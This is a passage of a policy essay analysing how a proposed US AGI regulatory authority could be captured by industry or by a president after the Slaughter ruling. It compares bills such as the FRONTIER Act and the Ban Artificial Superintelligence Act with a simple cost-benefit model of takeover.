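Industry might begin to capture an AGI authority long before a populist won office. Companies deal with their regulator every week, while most voters rarely think about it. Companies also have money and technical staff, and they can offer jobs to the regulator's officials. Capture is probably the more common danger, and it could happen under any kind of government.

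But *Slaughter* brings the two kinds of capture closer together. A company that wanted a favourable decision from an independent commission had to persuade most of its members, perhaps including some from the other party. If the president can dismiss them all, the company may need to persuade only him. He can then ask for something in return, such as public support or a version of the product that suits his politics.

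Comparing how an agency treats different companies can partly distinguish industry capture from political capture. If the industry as a whole has captured the agency, it should treat all competitors leniently, but if a ruler has captured it, its treatment of a company should depend on that company's relations with him. The United States showed signs of both in 2026. The accord on self-policing suggests industry capture, and the restrictions on Anthropic suggest political capture. Industry capture may happen more often, but political capture could be much harder to undo if the ruler used the authority to stay in power.

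### Leaders who are not populists

Populism may explain very little about why leaders try to control agencies, because ordinary leaders do it too. Roosevelt dismissed Humphrey long before the current populists took office. In 2021 Joe Biden dismissed Andrew Saul, the commissioner of Social Security, although a statute allowed his removal only for cause. Argentina's Mauricio Macri, a conventional conservative, also wanted the central bank's governor out.

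Populism could still change the calculation in two ways. It can lower *k*, because a takeover looks better to supporters who already believe the officials are enemies of the people. For example, *Supreme Court Deals Massive Blow to the Deep State* (Lucas and O'Neil, 2026), published on the day of the *Slaughter* decision, described officials with for-cause protection as "deep state actors" whom the old precedent had insulated. A president whose voters see officials this way may gain support by dismissing them. Populism can also raise *c*, since a leader who claims to speak for the whole people may find even minor resistance intolerable.

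The central bank studies only partly support this view. Populists got more from public pressure on central banks than other governments did, but they were no more likely to dismiss governors early. So populism probably makes capture somewhat more likely, but designers should not assume that an authority is safe just because the president belongs to a traditional party.

### Is presidential control capture at all?

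Many lawyers and judges object to calling a president's control of an executive agency "capture". Caruso (2026), in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, argues that for-cause protection had created officials who could set policy, prosecute and judge "with no meaningful check on their power". Voters' choice of president has less effect if he cannot direct the agencies. Humphrey's story supports her argument. He was a protected commissioner who despised his agency's mission, and the president who wanted him gone had just won a landslide election.

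The argument is especially strong for decisions about how much risk to accept from AI. Experts can estimate how likely a model is to help somebody build a weapon, but they cannot calculate how long a medical discovery should be delayed to reduce that danger by a given amount. People disagree about this for reasons unrelated to expertise. An authority that settled the matter for ten years at a time, whatever voters thought, would be technocratic in the sense that Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti criticise.

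Sotomayor replied that voters elect Congress too. Congress had passed the laws that protected commissioners, presidents had signed them, and later majorities could have repealed them. She conceded that nobody knows for certain whether presidential control will produce more accountability or more oppression, and thought this uncertainty was a reason to let elected politicians choose. This is a good answer to the claim that independent agencies are undemocratic, but it does not show that having them is wise.

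The democratic argument for presidential control is weaker when an AGI authority is publishing test results or deciding individual cases. Roberts wants voters to know whom to blame, but they cannot blame anyone for ignoring a warning they never heard about. A president who hides test results therefore weakens the accountability that is supposed to justify his control. In individual cases, voters may want stricter or looser licensing, but officials cannot learn from an election whether a particular company's model is safe. A president who decides that question according to the company's politics is not carrying out a mandate from voters.

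An authority that runs advanced AI itself also poses a distinct danger. The case for presidential control relies on voters' ability to remove the president later, but a president who could use the AI to watch opponents or manipulate an election might be able to prevent that. Roberts's reasoning assumes that elections will keep correcting mistakes, so it offers little guidance on an agency that could interfere with elections.

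### Comparing the proposals

By late 2026, members of Congress had proposed bodies with very different powers. The table gives rough judgements of how much a leader would want to capture each one (*v*) and how hard that would be after *Slaughter* (*k*).

| Proposal | Value of its powers (v) | Cost of takeover (k) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Very low, since its guidelines are voluntary | Low |
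| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | High, since testing comes before release | Low |
| FRONTIER Act | Moderate | Low for the office, higher for companies' published reports |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Very high | Low |

The Stop Rogue AI Act, from the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, would have NIST write guidelines on the safe use of AI agents. According to Common Dreams, the guidelines would be voluntary. A president would therefore gain little by taking control of this work, but the guidelines would also do little to restrain a reckless company.

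Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill in 2025 that went much further. It would make developers of the most powerful models submit them to the Energy Department before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The president appoints the energy secretary and can dismiss him, so a president could take control of the reviews just by instructing the secretary. Delaying a review could by itself badly hurt a company whose competitors release a new model every few weeks.

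### The superintelligence ban

The agency that would enforce the ban on superintelligence would be the most valuable to a government that took it over. In their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose a new cabinet-level agency that would monitor advanced AI at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means dissolution.

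Much would depend on who decides what counts as superintelligence. The summary's definition includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some people would say models on sale in 2026 already do this. The agency's head could then have wide discretion to decide whether a company's main product was legal, and a president could exploit that discretion to threaten one company and reassure another.

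Cabinet rank would give the agency influence but no independence, since presidents have long been able to dismiss cabinet members. The summary mentions no protection against removal, and any such protection would probably be void after *Slaughter*. The expert board would only advise, so it could object to a bad decision but not block it.

One part of the bill would make the agency harder to abolish, at least at first. It would halt development of advanced AI until the agency was working and had issued rules. If a president refused to set up the agency, companies could not resume development, so even an industry that disliked the agency would want it to open. That raises *a*, the cost of abolition, but makes capture more tempting by comparison.

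### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows the bill still in committee that September. Under the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the commerce secretary would appoint an Under Secretary for AI Security to write safety rules and license private organisations that check the largest developers. The bill's definition of the office sets no fixed term and gives no protection from dismissal, so the president could control it through the commerce secretary.

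A populist government would gain less by taking over the Under Secretary's office than by taking over a true licensing authority, because a large developer would have to register and pay a fee but would not need approval for each model. Still, a president who wanted to help or harm particular companies could use a few of the bill's details. The Under Secretary could raise, but not lower, the size thresholds that decide which developers the law covers. If he raised them far enough, the law would apply to almost nobody, even without being repealed. He would have to follow the criteria in the bill and take public comments first, and a court might stop him if the new thresholds were absurd.

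He would also have to revoke a private verifier's licence if he found that changes in technology had made its methods obsolete. AI changes so fast that he could plausibly say this about almost any method. He could therefore use the rule against a verifier that had criticised one of the president's allies.

The bill does more than the others to limit industry capture. Verifiers would have to prove their independence from the AI industry, disclose their funding, and send each assessment to the government and the developer at the same time. But each developer would hire its own verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave high ratings to many securities that later failed. A verifier that depended on a few large customers might feel the same pressure to give favorable assessments, even if it owned no shares in them.

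### Publication and enforcement by several bodies

The best protection in the FRONTIER Act is that it would require developers to publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments on their own websites before or when they release a new model. The White House silenced CAISSI by instructing one small office, but it could not silence several companies in the same way, because each would have its own legal duty to publish and could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for failing to do so.

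Compulsory publication makes capture less useful, since outsiders could compare the results with the government's decisions and notice favouritism. However, companies would be reporting on themselves. They could withhold details to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, although they would have to explain each omission publicly and give the Under Secretary the full text.

The bill also lets state attorneys general sue companies that break the reporting rules. Most states elect their attorney general, and the president cannot dismiss any of them. But if the federal government sues first, the states cannot sue over the same violations, and if it sues after they do, their cases must wait. An administration could therefore protect an ally by filing a weak case and perhaps settling it cheaply. A stronger bill would let the states continue their cases.

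Dividing powers among several bodies helps only if at least one of them is hard to capture. Suppose Congress splits the weakly protected authority in the model into a tester and a licensing body. Each has half of the original constraint, abolition cost and value (*c* = 1.5, *a* = 2, *v* = 3), and each costs 2 to capture. The leader gains 1 from capturing either, so he captures both. Suppose instead that the tester answers to Congress and would cost him 10 to capture. He would get −7 from capturing it, −2 from abolishing it and −1.5 from leaving it alone, so he leaves it alone. He can still capture the licensing body, but he cannot stop the tester from contradicting it.

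This arrangement is also consistent with *Slaughter*, which left room for bodies that investigate and inform. The arrangement would offer little protection if the president's party controlled Congress and did what he wanted, as Bukele's party does in El Salvador.

When the Supreme Court strikes down an official's protection from dismissal, it usually leaves the agency's other powers in place. If Congress created a strong, independent AGI authority, such a ruling could leave it strong but under the president's control. To prevent this, Congress could also write into the law that the authority's licensing powers lapse if a court removes its independence. A president would then gain much less by challenging the protection. But an AI company that wanted to escape licensing would gain a reason to challenge it, and if the company won, the country could lose its safety rules immediately.
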